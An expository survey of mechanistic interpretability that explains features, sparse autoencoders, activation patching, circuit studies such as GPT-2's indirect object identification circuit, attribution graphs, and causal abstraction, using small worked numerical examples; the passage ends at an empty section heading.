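# Isolating separate causal mechanisms inside neural networks

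## Circuits, features and causal mechanisms

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. People don't write the rules a trained network follows, and they can't find them just by looking at the numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the inside of trained networks to find out how they compute their outputs. Researchers often pick one behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase, and look for the parts of the network that matter for it. A more ambitious goal is to split the computation into separate causal mechanisms, which a person could describe, alter or remove one at a time while the others kept working as before.

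Isolating a network's mechanisms is attractive largely for practical reasons. An engineer who wanted to change one habit of a language model could edit the part responsible and know in advance that nothing else would change. Someone who had studied the model on news stories could predict what it would do with legal contracts, provided it used the same parts for both. The model would also be easier to study, since a person can understand a small part much sooner than a whole network, as long as the part behaves the same way when examined alone. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) share all of these aims in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They say that the usual methods, which approximate a network's layers with simpler functions, make it difficult to edit precisely or predict behavior on unfamiliar data.

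### Networks, features and circuits

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a list of numbers to each position in the text, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer and position for a particular input is called an activation. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns one activation into the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Within each layer, attention heads carry information between positions, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately, using many small units called neurons.

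A single neuron often stands for more than one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and interfering with it changes the network's behaviour with respect to both. The paper defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts. It may be "the colour red" or something people have no word for.

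Researchers therefore look for larger or differently shaped units. The usual candidate is the feature, which is a direction, or a subspace of a few dimensions, in the space of possible activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" both for the internal item and for the thing in the world it represents, so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean a direction in a network or a property of a photograph. Using the word only for the internal item is safest, whether or not that item has a human meaning.

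The leading explanation for why neurons are so mixed is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so three features stored in it must overlap. If their directions are unit vectors set 120 degrees apart, each has an overlap of −0.5 with the other two, and adding one unit of any feature lowers the reading along each of the others by half a unit. In a space of thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, but with enough features they do not vanish. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) calls this effect interference, and it is an obstacle to changing one feature at a time.

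A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes an activation x, computes a longer list h of feature strengths, and rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard version, which Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) set out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, the two steps are

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

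where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The other term charges for the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active on any one input, and λ fixes how heavy the charge is. Each column of W_dec is then a direction in activation space, a proposed feature. The dictionaries can be large: the SAE that Miller and colleagues adapted, for a model of about two billion weights, has 65,536 features.

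That formula rewards a sparse, accurate description of the activations and has no term for causal effect. A direction can therefore help describe them while having little influence on what the network does next. Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory. Cirillo and colleagues also note that the dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept someone wants to find.

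A circuit, unlike a single feature or neuron, is a set of parts and connections that accounts for the network's behaviour on a chosen task. The standard example is the induction head, which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) use in *Mechanistic?*, their history of the field's name. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model predicts B. Some attention heads search for an earlier A, and others attend to the token that came after it. This case is well understood, but it covers only part of the path from input to output. A full account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier B leads it to predict B.

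### Structural causal models

To speak precisely about causes inside a network, researchers borrow the structural causal model from statistics. Such a model lists some variables and gives one assignment for each. In the notation of Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, the assignment is

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i stands for the direct causes ("parents") of X_i, and U_i for whatever random influence the model leaves unexplained. The function f_i is the mechanism of X_i: the rule by which its value follows from its causes.

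A network fits this form easily, since one can write down every step of it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a small network with input X as a causal model of three variables: two hidden activations, H₁ and H₂, and an output Y. There is no randomness apart from the choice of input. Suppose, to have something to calculate with, that the mechanisms are

H₁ := 2X, H₂ := H₁ + 3, Y := H₂²

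With X = 1 the network computes H₁ = 2, H₂ = 5 and Y = 25.

An intervention deliberately changes one of these assignments. A hard intervention replaces the rule with a constant. Setting H₂ to 0 gives Y = 0, while H₁ remains 2 because it lies upstream of H₂. A soft intervention replaces the rule with another rule. With H₂ := H₁ − 3, the input X = 1 yields H₂ = −1 and Y = 1. The output changes for every input except X = 0, where Y is 9 under either rule.

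Most experiments on real networks use hard interventions. In an ablation, the researcher removes or neutralises a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is used because the component may never normally take the value zero. In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on a different input. For example, the toy network has H₂ = 7 and Y = 49 when X = 2. Copying that 7 into the run on X = 1 changes Y to 49, although H₁ is still 2.

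In language-model work the two inputs are usually a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it, and the researcher patches clean activations into the corrupted run. Asiaee scores the result as a recovery,

(g_patch − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

where g is some measure of the behaviour and the score is cut off at 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 that it restored all of it. H₂ scores 1 in the toy network, which is no surprise, because everything that reaches Y passes through H₂.

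Cirillo and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. On a recording of rain, the network's score for "vacuum cleaner" was 0.002. They then replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with that block's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score rose to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Replacing the output of the second or third block instead also changed the answer to vacuum cleaner.

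This is good evidence that those early blocks carry information that decides the answer, but it is no evidence of how they compute it. Likewise, patching H₂ in the toy network shows that H₂ matters, but the rule "add three" has to be discovered some other way.

### The independent causal mechanisms principle

In the toy network, one can replace the rule for H₂ and leave the rules for H₁ and Y unchanged. Causal researchers have long suspected that the world is built the same way. Schölkopf and colleagues state this suspicion as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". This means that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others.

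Their example is weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, and a table of both will look different in Austria and Switzerland because the stations stand at different heights. The rule by which height lowers temperature should be nearly the same in both countries. Moving all the stations uphill would not change that rule, and nobody could work it out from a list of heights alone. In this sense, the rule that relates temperature to altitude is independent of the one that determines where the stations stand, even though temperature and altitude are strongly correlated.

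Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, draw a related contrast between E = mc², which should hold whatever else changes, and a formula in which a country's output grows by 5 per cent a year, which holds until circumstances change. If mechanisms are independent, most of what a learner knows about one environment still applies in the next.

All of this is about the processes in the world that produce data. It may not be true of the inside of a network trained on that data, because a network could model a modular world without being at all modular itself. Miller and colleagues apply the principle to the features of language models, mainly as a property worth aiming for, and they train for it because they do not find it there already.

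Both halves of the hypothesis call for caution. If the "mechanisms" are whole layers, changing one rule without changing the others is trivial in any network, because an engineer can replace one layer and leave the remaining weights alone. The hypothesis is interesting only for finer pieces that correspond to something the network does. The claim about information looks doubtful. Training adjusts all of a network's layers together, and each layer has to suit the form of the previous layer's output, whereas the physics of temperature was not fitted to the heights of Austrian weather stations. One layer's weights therefore probably carry some information about the next layer's.

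### Three things called disentangled

Researchers usually call the separation they want "disentanglement", and they apply the term to representations, effects and mechanisms. Representations are disentangled when each feature tracks one concept. Effects are disentangled when changing a feature alters one concept in the output. Mechanisms are disentangled when each computation can be replaced on its own. People easily switch between these meanings, even though the differences matter.

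Suppose a network has a feature a that tracks exactly whether a sentence is positive, and a feature b that tracks exactly whether it is in the past tense. As representations they could hardly be cleaner. Now let the later layers compute

sentiment of output = a

tense of output = b + 0.5a

Raising a by 2 to make the text more cheerful also raises the tense score by 1. A researcher who only compared features with labels would miss this, because the labels show only what a tracks, and the side effect comes from how the network uses a.

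*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By correlational measures, most SAE features responded to only one of these concepts. But steering the model by setting the best feature for one concept to a high value often changed other concepts too. Strictly, steering tests effects, because it sets a value without changing any rule in the network, although the paper describes it as a test of independent mechanisms.

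Effects can be selective, too, while the mechanisms remain tangled. Let a network receive two numbers, x₁ for sentiment and x₂ for tense, and compute

m = x₁ + x₂, n = x₁ − x₂

a = (m + n)/2, b = (m − n)/2

so that a equals x₁ and b equals x₂, and let each drive its own output and nothing else. Changing a now affects sentiment alone. But replace the rule for m, say with m = 0, and both a and b go wrong, because the two computations share it. A similar gap turns up in causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover causal variables from raw data. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) has a pendulum example that meets the traditional standard of disentanglement although the learned mechanisms differ from the true ones.

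It is safer to infer disentangled changes from separate mechanisms than the reverse. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) defines modularity as a property of a trained image generator's internal structure and proves that, if a representation has it, any change to that representation is disentangled as long as the values stay within their normal range. Finding separate mechanisms is therefore a stronger result than finding disentangled changes, and it is also harder.

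### Whether trained networks have separate mechanisms

Much of the field proceeds as if neural networks contain separate mechanisms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists among the core assumptions of mechanistic interpretability that features and circuits are located in particular parts of a network and that complex computations combine simpler modular ones. Bushnaq and colleagues, who look for mechanisms in the weights, assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise there would be no separable parts to find. They acknowledge in a footnote that this presupposes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They compare it to an animal, which a biologist may divide into organs or cells depending on the question.

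Experiments can at least partly test this. Neuroscientists test for separate functions by double dissociation, in which damage at one site impairs one ability and spares another, and damage at a second site does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and applied this test to them. They compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli, and scored how cleanly ablation could disable either task alone.

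The result depended on what they ablated. In networks with tanh neurons, a common type, removing sets of individual neurons gave a score of 0.00, meaning no dissociation. Rotating the activation space first and removing subspaces instead raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear change of coordinates raised it to 0.47. In networks with softplus neurons, removing sets of individual neurons scored 0.59 without any change of coordinates. So a network can keep two tasks substantially separate in directions that don't line up with its neurons, even when the tasks look thoroughly mixed in the individual neurons. The m and n of the earlier example are a small case of this, since rotating and rescaling them recovers x₁ and x₂.

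The test was favourable because the two tasks share no computational requirements. For their pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues relied mainly on whether similar items lay close together in each subspace, which is evidence about representations. Even in the recurrent networks, deleting a subspace shows that one task can fail without the other, but it does not identify the rule the network uses for either task, or show that anyone could replace that rule and leave the rest of the network intact.

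## Circuit studies and what they leave mixed together

Ablation can show that a part of a network matters for a task. Circuit researchers also try to work out what each important part contributes and how the parts connect. In the classic example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts which of two people's names comes next in a sentence. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

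### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The task, indirect object identification, is to supply the name that belongs at the end of a sentence. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Wang and colleagues scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. Logits are the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

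A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 attention heads, of seven kinds, do much the same:

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
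| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

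Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output using what they call path patching. This technique runs the network on the original sentence but replaces one head's activation, along chosen routes out of that head, with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names. If those routes carry something the task needs, the logit difference drops. On the direct routes to the output, patching three heads in the late layers caused a large drop. When given a name, each of these three heads put that name among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers then used patching to look for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and continued in this way back towards the input.

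One experiment came close to isolating separate causal variables. The S-inhibition heads might signal to the name movers which name to avoid, or which position. Wang and colleagues built sentences that reversed one of these signals and kept the other. Both signals affected the name movers, position more than name, and together they accounted for all of the name movers' preference for "Mary". The same four heads therefore carry two variables, which a diagram with one box for "S-inhibition" would not show.

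More surprisingly, when they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Removing the parts that normally carry out a mechanism may therefore not remove the mechanism. Ablating one head at a time can also make an important head look dispensable.

### Testing a circuit

To check the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues neutralised every head outside it. They gave each one its average activation over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Write F(C) for the average logit difference that a circuit C then achieves, and F(M) for that of the full model. They set three tests:

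- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that circuit and model still agree after the same damage to both.
- **Minimality** requires that each head make a difference once some suitable set of other heads is gone. Every head passed, although some contributed as little as 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

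Completeness is the difficult criterion. Suppose a network has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either one is perfectly faithful by itself, but if its components are removed, the circuit has nothing left while the full model can still use the other copy. Wang and colleagues could not test every set K of components to remove, since there are too many. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the differences between the circuit and the model were small. A search designed to find bad cases then found a set with a difference of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit was clearly incomplete.

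None of the three scores tests what the parts do, so Wang and colleagues tested this with a prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they did this, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding another "John" had no such effect. This is good evidence for the general idea, though they admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

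Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this kind of check into a general method. A researcher writes down a proposed algorithm as a small graph and matches its steps to parts of the network. Suppose the proposal is that part A checks whether the first input number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two answers, and the third number is irrelevant. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A should carry the same information, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other should not hurt performance. Anything the proposal treats as irrelevant can take its value from a random input. The method makes all such swaps at once, working back from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

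Accounts that looked convincing often scored poorly. Redwood Research tested an account of a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. The account recovered 88 or 84 per cent of performance when it specified only some of the heads' inputs, and 72 per cent in its most detailed version. The simple account of induction heads recovered only 35 per cent in a two-layer model. Redwood Research raised this to 86 per cent by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens and by adding several other routes for information.

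Even a high score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing permits the same swaps for both, so it can't distinguish which one a part detects. Leaving inhibitory parts out of a proposed explanation can also make it look better than it is. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that its main contribution was a set of negative results, and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. He may be right about complete explanations, but an engineer who wants to change one behavior of a model may need much less.

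### Circuits made of features

One response to these troubles is to build circuits from parts smaller than attention heads. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used features from sparse autoencoders as the nodes. Their procedure, SHIFT, uses these circuits to remove from a classifier the features that a person judges irrelevant to its task. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that should identify someone's profession from a text but relies partly on gender. A person looks through the circuit, finds features that respond to feminine pronouns, and ablates them. Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT makes classifiers generalise better.

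SHIFT is a practical success for circuits, but it requires little separation between mechanisms. The person using it only has to know what the classifier should ignore. If a pronoun feature feeds five computations, deleting it disturbs all five, which is harmless as long as predicting the profession depends on none of them. The same deletion would be much riskier in a general-purpose language model, which uses pronouns for many tasks.

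Sparse autoencoders also leave the steps between features unexplained, since each describes the activation at one place. A transcoder is a similar model that learns to imitate a step of the computation: given the input to a feed-forward block, it produces the block's output through a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones:

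aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ a¹ + … + W_decˡ→ˡ aˡ

Here xˡ is the activation entering layer l, aˡ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷˡ approximates the output of its feed-forward block. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises errors and feature activity.

Replacing the feed-forward blocks with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues had left out those on which the original was at least 80 per cent confident. Still, the replacement disagreed with the original too often to be studied in its place.

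Their solution is to build a separate replacement for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as a fixed correction, and freeze each head's attention pattern at the values it has on that prompt. The outputs then match exactly, by construction. Freezing also makes the direct effects between features linear, so the effect of feature s on feature t is simply

A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

where a_s is the strength of s and w_s→t is the weight connecting them. A diagram of these effects is an attribution graph. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to the answer. Graphs like this can have millions of connections. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and gives up 20 per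 cent of the behaviour explained.

The graph's omissions are easy to miss because the outputs match so well. The corrections have no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show where they come from. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what information moved between words but not why the heads moved it. "National" has almost no influence in the example, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too. Several laboratories have since reproduced and extended attribution graphs in a joint project on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

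A more basic worry is that the replacement may compute the right answer differently from the network. Suppose a network's first block computes p = x₁ AND x₂, and its second block computes q = p AND x₃. A cross-layer feature in the first layer could detect that all three inputs are on and write q directly into the second block's output. The answers would always be correct, but q would no longer depend on p, so forcing p to zero would change q in the network but not in the replacement. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of shortcut in a small Boolean network and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by perturbing features in the original model, which is much better evidence than matching outputs. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

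### Recall and copying share the same heads

The main difficulty is that a part can belong to several computations, which would remain true even with better parts. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied this using prompts where recalling a fact from training and copying from the prompt lead to different answers. For example, after "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", recall leads to "Apple" and copying leads to "Google". GPT-2 small favoured the copied word on 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts.

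Ortu and colleagues followed both answers through the network by converting its intermediate activations into token scores. In the early layers, the fact was clearest at the subject, "iPhone", and the copied answer at the word "Google". In later layers, though, attention heads carried both answers to the end of the prompt, and the most active heads all attended to "Google", whichever answer they favoured. The heads that favoured the fact mostly lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple". Strengthening a few of these attention values made the factual answer much stronger.

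The two heads were the eighth head of the eleventh layer and the eleventh head of the twelfth, which Wang and colleagues had called negative name movers. When GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John, they lower the right answer's score, and when it chooses between Apple and Google, they lower the copied answer's score. They probably follow the same rule in both cases, reducing the score of whatever they attend to. A circuit for either task would correctly include them, but neither "hurts the answer" nor "helps recall facts" describes them well. Strengthening them to make the model more factual would probably make it worse at picking names.

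The recall and copying results also depend on the prompts. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small could recall only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts in its dataset, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts it could recall. After repairing the data, they reproduced most of the findings. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, they found much less specialisation among the heads. One head strongly favoured the copied word, and support for the fact was spread over several. Phrasing the prompt as a question instead of repeating the sentence lowered the copied word's score. In GPT-2 small, the edit that had strengthened recall did not work on topics that were rare in the original dataset, more than half of which was about vehicles and computers.

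Sharing of this kind is common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the circuits for indirect object identification and for a task about coloured objects shared about 78 per cent of their heads. It also cites a finding that the same name mover head can carry quite different signals when the wording of the prompt changes. Two circuits can therefore use the same head for different computations.

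### Different circuits, same computation

The reverse mistake is to find two different circuits and conclude that there are two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how reliable that inference is. They gave five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a pure copying task in which the model must predict D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. An automated method searched for a circuit by testing connections one at a time and removing those whose removal changed the model's output by less than a set amount. Three fresh samples of words for each model and word source produced 75 circuits.

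The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6 per cent, a small but statistically reliable difference. A researcher who extracted only one circuit for rare words and one for common words would find that most of their connections differed, and might well report two copying mechanisms.

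Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected the model's behaviour. They took the connections shared by all five conditions and added the other connections found for a single band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the gain on the other bands was 97 per cent as large. In the smallest model, which was bad at the task, the figure was 81 per cent. They also patched activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched-in activation at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

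Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, though the circuits worked about equally well on each other's test data. When several routes are good enough, a method that removes connections one by one keeps only some of them, and tiny differences in the data can determine which. Exhaustive searches of toy networks had already found many valid circuits for the same behaviour.

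The result also depends on how finely a test separates connections. If a circuit includes a connection from head A to head B, a strict test keeps only that connection, while a looser and more common test keeps every connection leaving A. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised the measured accuracy of the shared connections by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. The 87 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported is a score for a set of heads, so it is weak evidence about the particular connections between them.

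To check that these tests can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on feed-forward blocks. This time the circuits for the two rules did not transfer to each other at all. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave much the same result as the copying task.

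The evidence for a single copying mechanism is strong, but the extracted circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common ones, while circuits found on common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues plausibly attribute this difference to size, since the common-word circuits have fewer connections. An extracted circuit can therefore fail on inputs that the full model handles easily.

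### When two networks work the same way

If one computation has many circuits, comparing circuits piece by piece is a bad way to decide whether two networks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare whole families of circuits instead. They call a proposed algorithm an interpretation and a network that carries it out an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

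Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They make variants of each network by altering parts that lie outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then ask whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "closer" means easier to convert by a linear map. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once from each side, and s counts how often the variant was closer. The score, called congruity, is

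1 − |s/n − 1|

If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should win about half the time, so s/n and the congruity are both near 1. If the algorithms differ, the variant should win every time, so s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first measured congruity between transformers whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so congruity also reflects how different two algorithms are.

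On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier circuit studies, which found that the two families solve the task differently. Sun and Toneva conclude that studying the Pythia model with 160 million weights is enough to understand how the one with 2.8 billion does this task.

They also prove that the similarity of two networks' activations limits how different their interpretations can be:

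d_interp(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr(R₁, R₂) + e

The left side is the distance between the two interpretations' sets of implementations. On the right, d_repr is the distance between the networks' activations, e collects approximation errors, and each κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ from one another. A vague interpretation, such as "It finds the repeated name and outputs the other one," fits many networks, so its κ is large and the limit is weak.

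The conclusion about the small Pythia model therefore needs some caution. Its congruity with GPT-2 medium was higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why. The method also depends on knowing which parts of a network can be altered without changing its algorithm. For indirect object identification, that knowledge comes from published circuits, and the best-known of these failed its own completeness test.

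## How causal abstraction defines a separable mechanism

Circuit researchers often say that a network carries out an algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of what that means. It treats the network as a very detailed causal model and the algorithm as a simple causal model of the same process. The algorithm describes the network faithfully if it predicts the effects of interventions inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to features spread over many neurons and used it to define a separable mechanism.

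### An algorithm and a network

Suppose a task's input is four letters. P is 1 if the first two letters match and 0 if they don't, and Q is the same for the last two. The correct output is 1 when P = Q and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 for AABB and ABCD but 0 for AABC. Geiger and colleagues use the same task with shapes instead of letters.

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

P := [x₁ = x₂], Q := [x₃ = x₄], Y := [P = Q]

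A bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Now suppose that a network does the task with two neurons:

h₁ := [x₁ = x₂] + [x₃ = x₄]

h₂ := [x₁ = x₂] − [x₃ = x₄]

y := [h₂ = 0]

The neurons hold P + Q and P − Q. Their values are (2, 0) for AABB, (1, 1) for AABC, (1, −1) for ABCC and (0, 0) for ABCD.

Both of these are causal models, with a set of variables and one mechanism per variable. They give the same output on every input, but that is weak evidence that they work the same way, since a lookup table would also agree with them. Intervening on a variable is a stronger test. If the input is AABB and a researcher sets P to 0, the algorithm has Q = 1 and outputs 0. If the network works this way, it should contain something the researcher can change to get the same result.

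### When two models describe the same system

The general theory is older than its use on neural networks. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, worked out when a detailed model L and a simple model H can both be right about one system. Their condition, exact transformation, needs two translations. One, τ, turns a full state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. The other, ω, does the same for interventions. For every intervention i under consideration,

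τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

where L_i is the state that the detailed model reaches after intervention i. In other words, intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. A physicist who wants to know what heating does to a gas could follow every molecule and then work out the temperature and pressure, or could reason about temperature and pressure directly. If the simple model is exact, both routes give the same answer.

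Total cholesterol is an example of a failed translation. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but raising it seemed to increase the disease in some trials and reduce it in others. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease. Two diets can raise the total equally while one increases the risk of disease and the other reduces it, so no rule based only on the total can predict both effects correctly.

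Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, defined several relations between models, some stricter than others. They thought the cleanest was constructive abstraction, in which each simple variable has its own group of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion, and particularly useful for AI models. Strong abstraction is looser and doesn't require each simple variable to have its own group. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive. Constructive abstraction is the natural target for changing one mechanism at a time, because it specifies where each variable is.

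In the version Geiger and colleagues use, a researcher divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group of leftover variables that the algorithm ignores. For each of the algorithm's variables, a map turns the values of its group into a value of that variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the equation above holds for every intervention that sets whole groups to values the maps can translate.

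Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network for which this works with ordinary neurons. Four neurons in its first hidden layer form the group for P, the other four form the group for Q, and the later hidden neurons are leftovers. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to run one input with the values of P and Q from two others. Their code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of these.

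Any such matching breaks down into three steps: leaving out some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, replacing any negative result with zero, and the output is half their sum. Given 5 and 3, the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The first step leaves out the third neuron, so the output depends directly on the inputs. The second step merges the other two neurons into one variable, and the third records only which of them is positive. The result is a simple algorithm that checks which number is larger and then outputs that number.

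### Why swapping neurons fails

The letter network has no suitable groups. Suppose the network is running on the base input AABB, and the source input ABCD supplies a new value of P. P is 0 on the source, so the algorithm predicts an output of 0.

The neurons hold (2, 0) on the base and (0, 0) on the source. Copying the first neuron from the source gives (0, 0), which is what the network normally has when neither pair of letters matches. The swap has therefore changed Q as well as P, and the output is 1. Copying the second neuron changes nothing, because it is 0 on both inputs. Copying both also gives (0, 0) and an output of 1, so no choice of neurons gives the predicted 0.

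Like total cholesterol, h₁ adds up two things that need to stay apart. The network does hold them separately, but along different axes. Define

p = (h₁ + h₂)/2, q = (h₁ − h₂)/2

Since h₁ = P + Q and h₂ = P − Q, p always equals P and q always equals Q. On the base input, both are 1. Copying p = 0 from the source input and keeping q = 1 gives h₁ = p + q = 1 and h₂ = p − q = −1. The network then outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts.

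### Interventions that use the old mechanism

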